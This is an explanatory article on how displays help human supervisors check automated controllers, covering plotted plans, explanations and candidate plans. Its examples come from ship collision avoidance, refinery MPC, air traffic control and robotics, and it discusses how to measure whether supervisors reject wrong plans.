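# Helping human supervisors check an automated controller: plotted plans, explanations and a choice of candidate plans

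## What does a supervisor check, and how is good checking measured?

An automated controller measures a vehicle or process, decides what to do next and acts on that decision, with or without a person's approval. Such controllers hold ships on course, fly drones, move robot arms and run industrial plants. In many settings a human supervisor watches the controller, approves or refuses its plans, and can take over. Engineers and human factors researchers have tried three ways of making the supervisor's job easier. They plot the movement the controller intends, explain in words why it chose that movement, or offer the supervisor a few plans to choose from. For each aid, the question is whether it helps the supervisor stop more wrong plans or only leads them to agree faster and more often.

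Suppose another vessel is approaching a ship that has an automatic collision-avoidance system. The system proposes a turn and draws the new track on the officer's chart. The officer must approve the turn or take control of the ship before the two vessels get too close. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, put four experienced deck officers in roughly this position. They showed each officer four simulated encounters on video and asked for a written answer, accept or decline. The researchers reminded the officers that the situation was urgent, but the officers could pause and rewind, so they did not face the time pressure of a real watch.

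### How the controller arrives at a plan

What the officer has to judge depends on how the system came up with the turn. The planner in this study used model predictive control (MPC), a method that forecasts the results of many possible action sequences, picks the cheapest, carries out its first step and then repeats. On the ship it works like this:

1. The planner reads the ship's own position, course and speed, the movements of nearby vessels, and the course and speed that the autopilot would hold on the original route.
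2. It builds a set of candidates. Each candidate is one fixed change of course combined with one fixed change of speed, and "change nothing" is among them.
3. For each candidate it simulates where the ship would go and predicts where the other vessels will be. The simulated path is the planned trajectory, the sequence of future positions that the controller intends to bring about.
4. It scores each trajectory with a cost function, a formula in which lower is better. Here the formula adds up seven costs. They cover the risk of collision, compliance with the international collision regulations, a "transition" cost tied to the same regulations, departures from the autopilot's course and speed, and changes from the previous course and speed.
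5. It picks the trajectory with the lowest total.
6. The ship follows the first five seconds of that trajectory, and the planner starts again from the first step.

The planner looks for the trajectory τ that minimizes φ(S, τ) = Σ f(S, τ), where S is the situation and each f is one of the seven costs.

Invented numbers for a head-on meeting between two ships, with the costs merged into three, show how the total cost determines the choice of plan. The regulations require both ships to turn to starboard.

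| Candidate | Collision risk | Breach of rules | Departure from route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep course | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Turn 30° to starboard | 5 | 0 | 12 | 17 |
| Turn 30° to port | 4 | 40 | 12 | 56 |

The planner proposes the starboard turn. The port turn would pass the other ship slightly more safely, but the penalty for breaking the rules outweighs that. Suppose the other ship is about to swing across the starboard track, but the planner has assumed it will carry straight on. If the true collision cost of the starboard turn is then 70, its true total is 82, which is higher than the port turn's total. The planner's arithmetic is correct, but it has proposed a bad manoeuvre because its assumption about the other ship is wrong.

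A supervisor who confirms that the controller chose the lowest-cost plan has checked very little. The plan can still be wrong because a measurement or forecast is off, because the best manoeuvre was not among the candidates, or because the cost function may leave out something that matters. The best manoeuvre could well be missing when every candidate is a single fixed change of course and speed. The cost function that Jose and colleagues used had seven terms, none of which represented radio contact. In one of the encounters they staged, two vessels approached head-on, and three of the four officers declined the proposed manoeuvre because they wanted to contact the other vessels and then choose a manoeuvre that broke one of the regulations.

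Because the planner runs repeatedly, the ship is committed to only the next five seconds of the line on the chart, even though the whole line looks like a commitment. If the traffic moves unexpectedly, the next run can produce a different line, and the officer will have approved a plan that the ship is no longer following.

### How much the computer decides

An officer who approves or takes over is at one step on a scale that comes from work on undersea robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people control remote underwater vehicles and manipulators at different degrees of automation. At the bottom of their scale, the person does everything. At successively higher steps, the computer sets out all the options, narrows them to a few, suggests one, carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and acts unless the person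 vetoes the action in time. At the top, it acts alone.

Approval and veto can look almost identical on a screen. But if the supervisor is distracted, a controller that needs approval does not manoeuvre, which may itself be dangerous, while one that acts unless vetoed carries out a manoeuvre that nobody has checked.

Human factors researchers later added a second dimension, the stage of the work that the computer does. A computer can gather information, interpret it, choose an action or carry the action out, and it can do much or little at each stage. On a ship, tracking other vessels by radar is gathering, working out how near they will pass is interpreting, picking the turn is choosing, and moving the rudder is carrying out. The stages are fairly independent, so a ship could have fully automatic radar tracking and an officer who chooses every turn. Researchers say the degree of automation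 is higher when the computer does more within a stage or takes on work in a later one.

Supervision is difficult even for a conscientious officer. An officer who mostly approves turns gets less practice making them by hand, yet has to take over in the encounters that the system handles badly. The planner may have compared dozens of simulated futures, and the officer has only until the ships close to judge the result. Errors are also rare, which makes them harder to catch. The National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) puts monitoring for unexpected events first in a list of air traffic controllers' weaknesses, and describes these weaknesses as typical of skilled operators in other fields. If one plan in a thousand is wrong and an officer sees ten plans in a watch, a wrong one turns up about once in a hundred watches. Quick approval works for all the plans in between, which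 reinforces the habit.

Researchers pooled 18 experiments to estimate how much people's performance changes as more of the job is handed to the computer. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers used rank orders. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by how well people did, giving two conditions different performance ranks only if the difference was statistically significant. They then computed a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, for each experiment and averaged it across experiments. Tau runs from −1 (more automation always went with worse results) to +1 (more automation always went with better results).

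More automation helped with routine work while it functioned properly (an average of +0.51 over 16 experiments), but hurt the work people did by hand after it broke down (an average of −0.34 over nine). As automation rose, supervisors' awareness of the situation tended to fall (−0.29), and so did the workload they reported (−0.24), though results for both varied a good deal between experiments.

The trade-off looked steepest where the computer goes from interpreting information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of that point, the correlations were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. Only two of the six seem to have measured manual work after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The researchers' interpretation was that choosing an action keeps a person informed about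 the situation, and that people who no longer choose are less ready when they have to.

These numbers may not apply directly to the ship's officer. Students took part in all but four of the experiments. More importantly, "failure" here meant a complete breakdown, after which people had to do the task themselves. Such a breakdown is hard to miss, whereas the officer has to notice a bad turn that is drawn neatly on a chart and easy to overlook. The pooled analysis counted following wrong advice as one of several signs of lost awareness, but gave no separate figure for it. More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt the empirical support for predictions based on levels of automation, suspect that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and want research to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers of real operating environments face.

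Even with these doubts, the finding about choosing an action helps explain why people try to improve displays. A system that proposes a turn has already chosen the action. Plotted plans and explanations are attempts to restore some of the understanding the supervisor would have gained by choosing, while a set of candidate plans gives back part of the choice.

### What a display can tell the supervisor

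Researchers use the word transparency for displayed information about what the automation perceives, intends, reasons and expects to happen. The most widely used account of it comes from the US Army Research Laboratory, where Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, sorted such information into three levels:

- Level 1 covers the system's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. For the ship, this is the turn to starboard and the track on the chart.
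- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind the action, including the constraints the system took into account. The original course would have passed too close to the other vessel, for instance, and a port turn would have broken the rules.
- Level 3 covers what the system expects to happen: the predicted outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty in both. On the bridge this might be the forecast distance at the closest point, with some indication of how far to believe it.

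The levels borrow from an older account of situation awareness, in which a person first perceives the elements of a scene, then understands what they mean together, and then projects what will happen next. Each level in that account builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues do not require a display's levels to do so. They suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, not the reasoning. They also expect more information to mean more work for the operator, at least until designers find ways to combine it.

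In the invented head-on meeting above, the mistake was in the forecast of the other ship. Level 1 would have shown the officer a sensible-looking starboard turn, and level 2 would have given a correct account of why the planner preferred it, but neither would have revealed the error. The officer would have needed level 3, which shows the forecast, and would still have had to doubt that forecast.

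### Counting good and bad approvals

To test whether a display improves checking, an experimenter needs plans known to be right or wrong and a record of whether the supervisor accepted each one. The supervisor can accept a right plan (a hit), refuse a right plan (a miss), refuse a wrong plan (a correct rejection) or accept a wrong plan (a false alarm). These terms come from signal detection theory, where the "signal" is whatever the observer should say yes to, in this case a right plan. Accepting a wrong plan is therefore a false alarm, even though nobody raises an alarm. The literature calls this kind of error, accepting wrong automated advice, overreliance.

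These outcomes give four measures:

- The hit rate, H, is the number of right plans accepted divided by the number of right plans.
- The correct rejection rate, CR, is the number of wrong plans refused divided by the number of wrong plans. The false alarm rate, F, is what remains: F = 1 − CR.
- Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F). It measures how well the supervisor tells right plans from wrong ones, whatever their general willingness to agree.
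- Bias is c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]. A negative value means that the supervisor leans towards agreeing.

The function z converts a proportion to a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The underlying idea is that the supervisor forms an impression of how sound each plan is. Right plans make better impressions on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the two groups' averages. The supervisor says yes to any plan whose impression is above some threshold, and bias is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the groups.

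An invented example shows why all four are needed. Of 100 plans, 75 are right and 25 are wrong, and supervisors see them on display A or display B.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right plans accepted (of 75) | 60 | 69 |
| Wrong plans refused (of 25) | 15 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 84% |
| Hit rate | 80% | 92% |
| Correct rejection rate | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.09 | 1.66 |
| Bias, c | −0.29 | −0.58 |
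| Wrong plans let through | 10 | 10 |

Display B scores higher than display A on accuracy and sensitivity, and supervisors refused only 6 good plans with it, compared with 15 with display A. That is a real improvement, because at sea each of those refusals is a needless takeover with its own risks. But supervisors accepted ten wrong plans with either display, so display B is no better if their purpose is to stop wrong plans, and an experimenter who reported only accuracy and sensitivity would leave that out.

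Sensitivity can rise without supervisors catching more wrong plans. Supervisors using display B tell right plans from wrong ones better, but they have a lower threshold for agreeing, and in this example the two changes cancel exactly for the wrong plans. With display B's sensitivity and display A's threshold (c = −0.29), they would have approved between seven and eight wrong plans instead of ten. Their accuracy would have been about 83%, slightly below the 84% they actually reached. When most plans are right, accuracy scores favour supervisors who tend to agree, and this effect is stronger the better the controller is. A supervisor who approved all 100 plans without looking would score 75%, the same as the supervisors who checked carefully using display A.

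Sensitivity is also unreliable at the extremes. If a supervisor accepts every plan, H and F both equal 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual correction replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of right plans for H and of wrong plans for F. For the supervisor who approves all 100 plans, this gives a d′ of about 0.42, even though the supervisor has not distinguished right plans from wrong ones. The value is above zero only because there are more right plans than wrong ones, which is another reason to look at the correct rejection rate itself.

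A fifth outcome, which none of these measures covers, is that the operator rightly overrides a wrong plan but then makes the wrong adjustment. Chen and colleagues include it in their table of decisions. Most experiments stop at the refusal, so an officer who refuses a bad turn and then steers into a different danger counts as a correct rejection.

The pattern in the invented example occurs in practice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 undergraduates each completed 200 missions, choosing between two uninhabited vehicles in each. A decision aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. The students had at most 25 seconds to agree or pick the other. For half of the missions, they saw little more than how the aid ranked the importance of each factor. For the other half, they also saw how it had calculated each vehicle's scores and the outcomes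 it predicted. The fuller display raised the hit rate and sensitivity, sped up correct decisions and shifted bias towards agreeing with the aid. The correct rejection rate did not change detectably.

That result comes from one laboratory task with novices, and pooled analyses of transparency experiments are a better guide to how general it is. The experimenters also made a quarter of the recommendations wrong, a much higher error rate than at sea, partly to have enough data. If only one in a thousand had been wrong, each student would have needed tens of thousands of missions to produce a meaningful correct rejection rate. People who have learned that a quarter of the advice is bad presumably check more carefully than people who have never seen a bad plan. How carefully they check also depends on the time and effort needed to find out whether a plan is sound.

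The students also reported trusting the aid more with the fuller display, although the aid was no more reliable. Some of that added trust may have been deserved, since the aid was helping them make more good decisions, but they still caught the same share of its bad advice. Chen and colleagues warn against treating higher trust as the aim, because a display that reveals a system to be unreliable should lower people's trust in it.

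Ratings of trust, usefulness or satisfaction therefore do not measure oversight. The four officers on the simulated ship gave the explanations they saw generally favourable marks out of ten, but an officer who approved every turn without checking it could have given the same marks. Jose and colleagues did not score the officers' decisions as right or wrong, and they acknowledge that the novelty of the display may have raised the marks.

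## What can a supervisor learn from a plotted plan?

The simplest way to show a ship's officer a proposed turn is to draw the new track on the chart, but the line alone can mislead. Ships whose tracks cross are only in danger if they reach the crossing at about the same time, so the officer needs time marks on both tracks. In an invented example, the new track crosses another vessel's track at right angles, which looks alarming. The ship, at 12 knots, passes the crossing after six minutes, and the other vessel, at 15 knots, gets there after ten. They come closest about two and a half minutes after the ship has crossed, when they are roughly 0.6 nautical miles apart.

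The other vessel's track is only a forecast. If the vessel could reach the crossing two minutes earlier or later than expected, the closest distance could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9 miles. Whether that is acceptable depends on the minimum distance the officer must keep. If the minimum is half a mile, the plan meets it if the vessel arrives on time but not if it arrives two minutes early.

A plot can show the intended path, its timing, the forecast movement of others, the uncertainty in that forecast and the limits on the plan. Chen and colleagues' transparency scheme places the path at level 1, the limits at level 2, and the forecasts and their uncertainty at level 3. Supervisors have to work out for themselves whatever the plot omits.

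### Predictor displays

Engineers drew forecasts for human operators long before most controllers could plan. Ziebolz and Paynter proposed the predictor display in 1953, and Kelley developed the idea from 1960. *A Fundamental Study of Predictive Display Systems* (Warner, 1969) reviewed the early work for NASA. Usually, a computer started a model of the vehicle from the vehicle's current state, ran it forward much faster than real time and drew the result on the operator's screen as a path or a few points. It then reset the model to the vehicle's new state and ran it again.

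Such a forecast depends on what happens to the controls in the meantime, and Warner sorted predictor displays by the assumption they made:

- On-line prediction assumes that the operator leaves the controls as they are.
- Off-line prediction assumes some other sequence, for instance that the operator lets go of the controls after a short delay.
- Exploratory prediction lets the operator try a control input on the model first, and apply it to the vehicle once the predicted result looks right.
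- Supervisory prediction is for a vehicle under automatic control. The fast model includes a copy of the automatic controller, and the operator monitors the forecast.

Supervisory prediction is the closest predecessor of the track on the ship's chart. Model predictive control doesn't need the separate copy, because the controller has already computed a forecast to choose its plan.

Warner's experiment compared exploratory prediction, on-line prediction and an ordinary display without a forecast. Operators had to bring a simulated object to a target state as quickly as possible, using a control with three settings. The object had inertia and nothing to slow it down, so the hard part was judging when to reverse the push. With exploratory prediction, operators' timing was about equally accurate however the object behaved, and on-line prediction was nearly as good. With the ordinary display,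 results varied more and generally got worse the further ahead operators had to predict in their heads.

Warner concluded that predictive displays could help when operators have a lot of information to process and must look some way ahead. The results support the claim that a drawn forecast can replace mental forecasting. But the operators in the experiment were steering, so the results give little indication of whether someone who only monitors would notice a wrong forecast. Warner also listed the accuracy of the model and of the data that update it among the properties that affect performance, and a person monitoring depends on both.

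### The MPC elucidator

A refinery controller's plan is a set of future values for temperatures, pressures, flows and valve positions, rather than a course that can be drawn on a chart. The controller first works out the most profitable steady state within the plant's limits, then a series of moves to reach it. It may calculate 60 to 120 future moves for a variable and repeat the whole calculation every minute.

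Engineers divide the variables into three groups. The controller can adjust manipulated variables, such as valves. It tries to keep controlled variables, such as a product's temperature, within limits. It can measure disturbance variables, such as the outside air temperature, but cannot influence them.

In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) designed a display for the operators of such controllers. They began with a cognitive task analysis, a study of what people need to know and decide in their work. They found that the existing displays, which were tables of numbers spread over several pages, did not support operators well in monitoring the controller, diagnosing problems or adjusting it.

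Jamieson, Guerlain and Bullemer, three of the four designers, also hold a patent on a gauge for showing a process variable, *Process variable gauge interface and methods regarding same*. A related patent, *Multivariable process matrix display and methods regarding same*, describes a full screen for operators of these controllers and explains in more detail what was wrong with the tables. To see how close a variable was to its limit, an operator had to read several numbers and work out how they were related. Plots of past values took up so much space that operators had to call them up one after another. One table showed how strongly each manipulated variable affects each controlled variable, which engineers call the gain, but mostly process engineers used it.

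The patented screen puts three regions side by side:

- An overview gives each variable a small icon that traces the shape of its recent trend, for instance whether it is rising steadily or at an increasing rate. The icons sit together by plant component, so that operators can spot an unusual pattern among dozens of variables. Other plots can show how well the controller is optimizing the process and how hard it is working to adjust the manipulated variables.
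- A matrix lists controlled variables along one side and manipulated variables along the other, with the gains in the cells. Beside each variable, a small gauge can mark its current value against its limits, and a symbol can mark how the controller is trying to optimize it. An indicator compares the number of manipulated variables still available with the number of controlled variables at their limits or fixed targets.
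- A detail region shows one selected variable and its limits. The operator can change a limit by typing a number or dragging a flag.

The limits deserve this much space because an out-of-date limit can lead the controller to a bad plan. Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues discuss one such case, raised earlier by Guerlain and colleagues, in *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*. Operators sometimes tighten a variable's limits because an instrument is faulty or local conditions are unusual. Conditions may take days or weeks to return to normal, and by then nobody remembers to restore the limits. With the limits still tight, the controller has lost one of its means of control and may compensate with an undesirable move elsewhere.

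For example, suppose one extra unit of feed raises a reactor's temperature by 2 degrees, and opening a cooling valve by one step lowers it by 1 degree. The temperature is at its upper limit when a change in the weather adds 2 degrees. If the valve can open by six steps, the controller can raise the feed by 2 units, because 2 × 2 − 6 + 2 = 0. If someone fixed the valve in place during a repair and forgot to release it, the controller has to cut the feed by 1 unit, because 2 × (−1) + 2 = 0. A plot of the planned feed and temperature would show the feed falling smoothly and the temperature staying within its limit, which would not look suspicious. An operator who could also see that the valve's upper and lower limits were both set to its current position would have a reason to investigate.

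An older experiment with power-plant displays gives some support for bringing related data together. When sensors failed, people diagnosed the fault fastest and most accurately with the most integrated display, even though it contained no extra data. However, they detected the fault fastest with a display that did little to integrate the data. A refinery operator needs to both detect and diagnose faults, and the experiment suggests that the same layout may not be best for both.

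Guerlain and colleagues presented the elucidator as a case study in design. They argued that a good interface can make advanced automation simpler to operate and easier to understand. Better understanding may well help operators stop bad control moves, but measuring how much it helps would require counting the moves they stop.

Companies also did not implement the product as widely as expected, according to industry contacts of Elnawawi and colleagues, who found in 2021 that many commercial packages still had the problems it was meant to solve. Their main example is a controller with more than 100 variables, which runs a catalytic cracking unit at the Burnaby refinery in British Columbia. Each variable has a measured value, a target, an upper limit and a lower limit, so an engineer might have to investigate over 400 trends when something goes wrong. Far fewer fit on a screen, and people who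 spread them over several pages soon can no longer compare them.

Operators often turn off a controller they cannot follow. Ranjan and Kaisare, in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC)*, describe earlier reports that operators did so because the controller's move differed from their own or because they did not understand it. They point out that a correct move can look wrong to an operator. A display that explains surprising moves could therefore keep operators from turning the controller off needlessly, which would be valuable even if they caught no more bad moves than before. Ranjan and Kaisare found few studies that had measured such difficulties, and built a simulated chemical plant to measure them.

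### Drawing every safe manoeuvre

A plot of one plan leaves the supervisor to imagine the alternatives. For air traffic control, researchers have developed a display that draws all of them at once, called the solution space diagram. Controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. For aircraft at the same height, the diagram works like this:

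1. Take the aircraft that the controller is directing, A, and a neighbour, B, at a distance of d miles. Imagine a circle with a radius of 5 miles around B.
2. Consider A's motion relative to B, which is A's velocity minus B's. If this relative motion points into the circle, A will come too close. The dangerous directions form a cone around the line from A to B, with a half-angle of arcsin(5/d). That is about 7° when B is 40 miles away and 30° when it is 10 miles away.
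3. Add B's velocity back. This moves the tip of the cone to B's velocity, so the cone now marks the actual headings and speeds at which A would come too close to B.
4. Keep only the part of the cone that lies within the range of speeds A can fly. On a circular diagram of headings and speeds, this appears as a roughly triangular zone.
5. Repeat the process for every neighbour. The headings and speeds left uncovered are safe.

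The controller can then judge a proposed heading and speed by where it falls on the diagram. It leads to a conflict if it falls inside a triangle and is safe if it falls in open space. If it is safe, the controller can also see whether another safe choice would take the aircraft closer to its planned route. The controller decides how to balance safety margin against efficiency.

The diagram is accurate only if the positions used to draw it are accurate. Some of the data come from the aircraft's own broadcasts of position and speed. Several field studies have found differences of up to 7.5 miles between broadcast and radar positions. If B is 30 miles directly ahead of A, flying across A's path, and B's broadcast position lags 7.5 miles behind its true one, the cone appears on the diagram about 14° to one side of where it should be. The true cone covers nearly 10° on each side of the line from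 A to B, so roughly three-quarters of the dangerous directions of relative motion appear safe. Advice that an automated system calculates from the same broadcasts will contain the same error.

A controller can catch such an error because the radar screen plots B's position from a different source. Each triangle should point roughly towards the aircraft that causes it, so one that points at empty sky suggests an error. The mismatch is hard to see in heavy traffic, when triangles overlap, and too small to notice when B is more than about 50 miles away.

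Researchers at Delft University of Technology tested whether making the link between triangles and aircraft more explicit would help people find faulty advice. The participants were 16 students and staff who knew the diagram but had no professional air traffic control experience. All could open the diagram for any aircraft. Eight could also hover over an aircraft to highlight its triangle, or click on a triangle to highlight its aircraft.

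Participants watched simulated traffic while the system occasionally advised a new heading or speed for one aircraft. If they didn't accept or reject the advice within 30 seconds, the system carried it out. In half of the measured runs, one aircraft's broadcast position lagged 7.5 miles behind its radar position, which made three of the four pieces of advice wrong. Traffic followed orderly streams in some runs and scattered routes in others. The researchers asked participants to think aloud to learn whether they had found the faulty aircraft and understood the fault.

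In scattered traffic, more of the people with the explicit links diagnosed the fault correctly (p = 0.046). That group also rejected more wrong advice overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups often accepted wrong advice, and only three of the 16 people rejected nearly all of it. With so few people and so many comparisons, a p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence.

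Rejection rates were poor partly because participants could steer an aircraft only after the system had given advice about it. Many wanted to steer, so they accepted advice, sometimes without agreeing with it, to gain control of the aircraft and then gave it their own instructions. The researchers also suspected that placing the accept button above the reject button encouraged people to accept. Other participants noticed a mismatch but took it for a sideways error, so they thought the advice was inefficient when it was unsafe. They accepted the advice, adjusted it and had to intervene again later because they had not found the real problem.

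The links did not make checking quicker either. When a fault occurred in orderly traffic, people who had the links opened more diagrams and took longer to respond. The links seem to have encouraged them to explore the traffic and look for their own solutions. Even in runs without a fault, participants gave about 55% more instructions than the task required. The researchers saw a dilemma, because a display that shows every workable manoeuvre makes it easier to judge a proposal but also gives people more reasons to disagree with a sound one.

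### Judging plotted motion in robots and cars

A robot arm's path is harder to judge on a flat screen than an aircraft's, because the supervisor has to work out depth. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues drew the planned motion in a mixed-reality headset, which lays an image of the moving arm over the wearer's view of the real robot and table. In an experiment published in 2017, they asked 32 people to say whether each planned motion would hit blocks on the table, with the headset, a two-dimensional display or no visualization. People using the headset were 16% more accurate and took 62% less time than with the next best alternative.

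This tests error detection directly, because each motion either would or would not hit a block. But the accuracy figure combines both kinds of motion, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from catching collisions and how much from approving safe motions. Collisions are also errors that anyone can see in a picture from the right angle. A supervisor would miss a collision-free path to the wrong block unless they knew which block the robot should pick up.

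Research on automated cars more often measures how people feel about the display. In a 2022 online study, Colley and colleagues showed 216 people a recorded drive, with graphics on a simulated windscreen showing what the car had detected, what it predicted other road users would do, and the manoeuvre it planned. They measured trust, mental workload, situation awareness and perceived safety. These measures make sense for passengers, who may be more comfortable if they can see that the car is about to brake for a cyclist.

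A driver who must be ready to take over needs something different from the same display, which is help noticing a wrong path in time to intervene. To test whether the display gives that help, an experimenter would have to include drives in which the planned path is wrong, for instance because it ignores the cyclist, and compare how many drivers intervene in time with and without the path on the windscreen.

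### Motion that reveals its goal

Supervisors often watch the machine and only glance at a screen, so the machine's movement can show them its plan. In 2013, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished predictable motion, which matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, from legible motion, which lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently from the beginning of the movement.

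Predictability and legibility can conflict. Suppose a robot's hand is 40 cm in front of a row with two cups, one 10 cm to the left and one 10 cm to the right, and the robot is going to pick up the right-hand cup. The predictable path is a straight line, about 41 cm long, but early on it looks much like a straight path to the left-hand cup. A more legible path, about 44 cm long, first swings out to the right until the hand is directly in front of the right-hand cup, then goes straight forward.

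Dragan and colleagues modelled the observer as someone who expects efficient movement and asks which goal would make the movement so far look efficient. In their model, the probability that the observer assigns to a goal G is

P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(−C − V(now, G) + V(start, G)) × P(G).

C is the cost of the path so far, V is the lowest possible cost of reaching G from a given point, and P(G) is how likely the observer thought G was beforehand. If the path so far is a detour on the way to G, then C + V(now, G) is much larger than V(start, G), and G becomes unlikely.

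For the two cups, assume every 5 cm of movement counts as one unit and the observer initially considers both cups equally likely. After moving 10 cm forward, a hand on the straight path is 2.5 cm to the right. Its remaining distances to the two cups differ by about 1.6 cm, and the observer gives the right-hand cup a probability of 58%. On the legible path, the hand is 10 cm to the right at that point, the distances differ by about 6 cm, and the probability is 77%.

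If the robot is reaching for the wrong cup, legible motion gives a supervisor more time to notice and stop it. But a supervisor who already knows the goal may mistake the sideways swing for a fault and stop a robot that was working correctly. A plot with the goal marked on it would give the same information without the detour, provided the supervisor is looking at it. Neither legible motion nor a plot reveals an obstacle the robot has failed to detect.

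### Mallard's operational display

Air traffic controllers also have expectations about how a sensible plan looks. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, note that optimization methods often produce trajectories that meet every mathematical requirement but look erratic to controllers. Their system, Mallard, chooses from a ranked library of standard manoeuvres informed by expert controllers. It is for airspace where aircraft follow fixed, satellite-guided routes with parallel lanes on either side.

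Every few seconds, Mallard simulates traffic up to an hour ahead under several conditions, such as changes in wind, slow pilot responses and a 15-minute loss of radio contact. When it predicts a conflict between two aircraft, it tries the manoeuvres in order of rank. It might move both aircraft to parallel lanes, and if that fails, tell one to descend. After each attempt it simulates the whole sector again to check for new conflicts. It accepts the first complete plan that keeps all aircraft safely apart. If it cannot find one within three successive changes, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied flight levels and alerts a human controller.

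Kent and colleagues propose two ways of showing all this. A detailed view, for training and later review, lets controllers step through each conflict and see how Mallard classified it, which manoeuvre it selected and how the flight plans changed. A simpler view, for live operations, shows the proposed trajectories, the predicted points at which Mallard will issue instructions, the instructions ready for the controller to review, and conflict alerts with suggested solutions. It shows the reasoning only if the controller asks for it, because the designers worry that the full detail would overload controllers during routine work.

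This is a reasonable guess about how much effort checking takes, but nobody had tested it on controllers when the paper appeared. Kent and colleagues had built prototypes of both views and left their evaluation to future work. In walkthroughs, UK controllers said that Mallard's logic broadly resembled their own reasoning and that its manoeuvres were sound for the situations they saw. The walkthroughs did not measure whether controllers using the sparse display would notice a bad plan. Familiar manoeuvres could make a bad plan harder to notice, since it would look like something a controller might have chosen.

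### What the plot leaves out

Mallard's plotted trajectories also do not show why it chose a plan. If a line shows an aircraft descending, the supervisor cannot tell whether Mallard tried a lane change first and found that it caused another conflict, or skipped it because lane changes do not apply to that type of conflict. Mallard stops at the first safe plan, so there may be a better one that it never checked. Controllers who wonder why the aircraft is not changing lanes need a contrastive explanation, which compares the chosen plan with a named alternative.

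A plot also omits whatever the planner omitted. Mallard assumes that aircraft follow their instructions, that the route structure remains usable and that the weather is not severe. If a storm closes a lane, and the display shows neither the storm nor the assumption, a trajectory through that lane looks as good as any other. Likewise, the ship's plotted route does not show radio contact, which the planner left out of its scoring. Experienced supervisors may fill these gaps from their own knowledge, but the plot does not prompt them to.

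Errors in the underlying data are the hardest to see. Kent and colleagues acknowledge that poor data or modelling errors would carry through to Mallard's decisions. Mallard uses the same simulation to find conflicts and to check its solutions, so if an aircraft's position is wrong in that simulation, its trajectory can pass every check and appear well separated on the screen. Drawing the plan more clearly would not help. The people in the Delft experiment had a chance of finding the fault only because their screen used radar for the aircraft and broadcasts for the triangles, and the two did not match.

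## How are explanations of a controller's choice produced?

An officer who sees a starboard turn plotted on the chart may wonder why the ship doesn't slow down instead. A contrastive explanation would compare the turn with slowing down, and would be short because it leaves out most of what went into the choice.

People do seem to ask about plans in this way. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people videos of three automated planning tasks and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and 151 compared something in the plan with an alternative. In 75 questions, the most common kind, participants asked why the plan included a certain action. In another 35, they asked why it used one action rather than another. These participants already understood the tasks, though. When engineers introduced automated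 planning for drilling, users first asked how the system worked in general, and asked about particular choices only once they understood and trusted it.

### From a cost function to a sentence

Jose and colleagues could generate such comparisons directly because each of the seven terms in their ship planner's cost function stands for something a navigator recognizes. Their program works like this:

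1. It simulates the ship and the other vessels five seconds ahead and runs the planner again. It repeats this until the planner first departs from the autopilot's course or speed, or until the forecast reaches too far ahead to be reliable.
2. It compares the trajectory chosen at that future moment with two alternatives. One is the original route. The other is the cheapest candidate with a given characteristic, such as a port turn, a lower speed or a smaller departure from the route.
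3. For each alternative, it lists the cost terms on which the chosen trajectory scores better.
4. It picks the term with the largest difference. In symbols, it picks the f that maximizes f(S, τ′) − f(S, τ\*), where τ\* is the chosen trajectory and τ′ the alternative.
5. It replaces the cost with a quantity that means something to a navigator. Collision risk becomes the distance at the closest point, and a breach of the regulations becomes the number of the rule.
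6. It inserts that quantity into a ready-made sentence.

Simulating ahead gives the officer time to read the explanation before the ship has to turn. However, the explanation is then about a predicted decision, which may change before the ship gets there. Such a change was unlikely in the study, where the other vessels moved in straight lines and the planner knew their exact positions.

Suppose another vessel is crossing from starboard and the ship has to give way. With invented costs, merged into three terms, the planner might compare these candidates:

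| Candidate | Collision risk | Breach of rules | Departure from route | Total | Closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep course | 75 | 25 | 0 | 100 | 0.1 miles |
| Turn 20° to starboard | 22 | 0 | 10 | 32 | 0.6 miles |
| Turn 40° to starboard | 8 | 0 | 20 | 28 | 0.9 miles |

The planner proposes the 40° turn. This turn scores 67 better than the original route on collision risk and 25 better on the rules, so the officer reads that the ship will pass at 0.9 miles rather than 0.1. If the second alternative has to stay closer to the original route, the best-scoring candidate is the 20° turn. The proposed turn scores 14 better than the 20° turn on collision risk but 10 worse on departure from the route. The officer reads that the ship will pass at 0.9 miles rather than 0.6, but reads nothing about the larger detour.

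An officer who only needs to keep half a mile away might well prefer the smaller turn. The officer also can't tell how close the decision was. If the designers had weighted departures from the route 50% more heavily, the 20° turn would have won with a score of 37 against 38.

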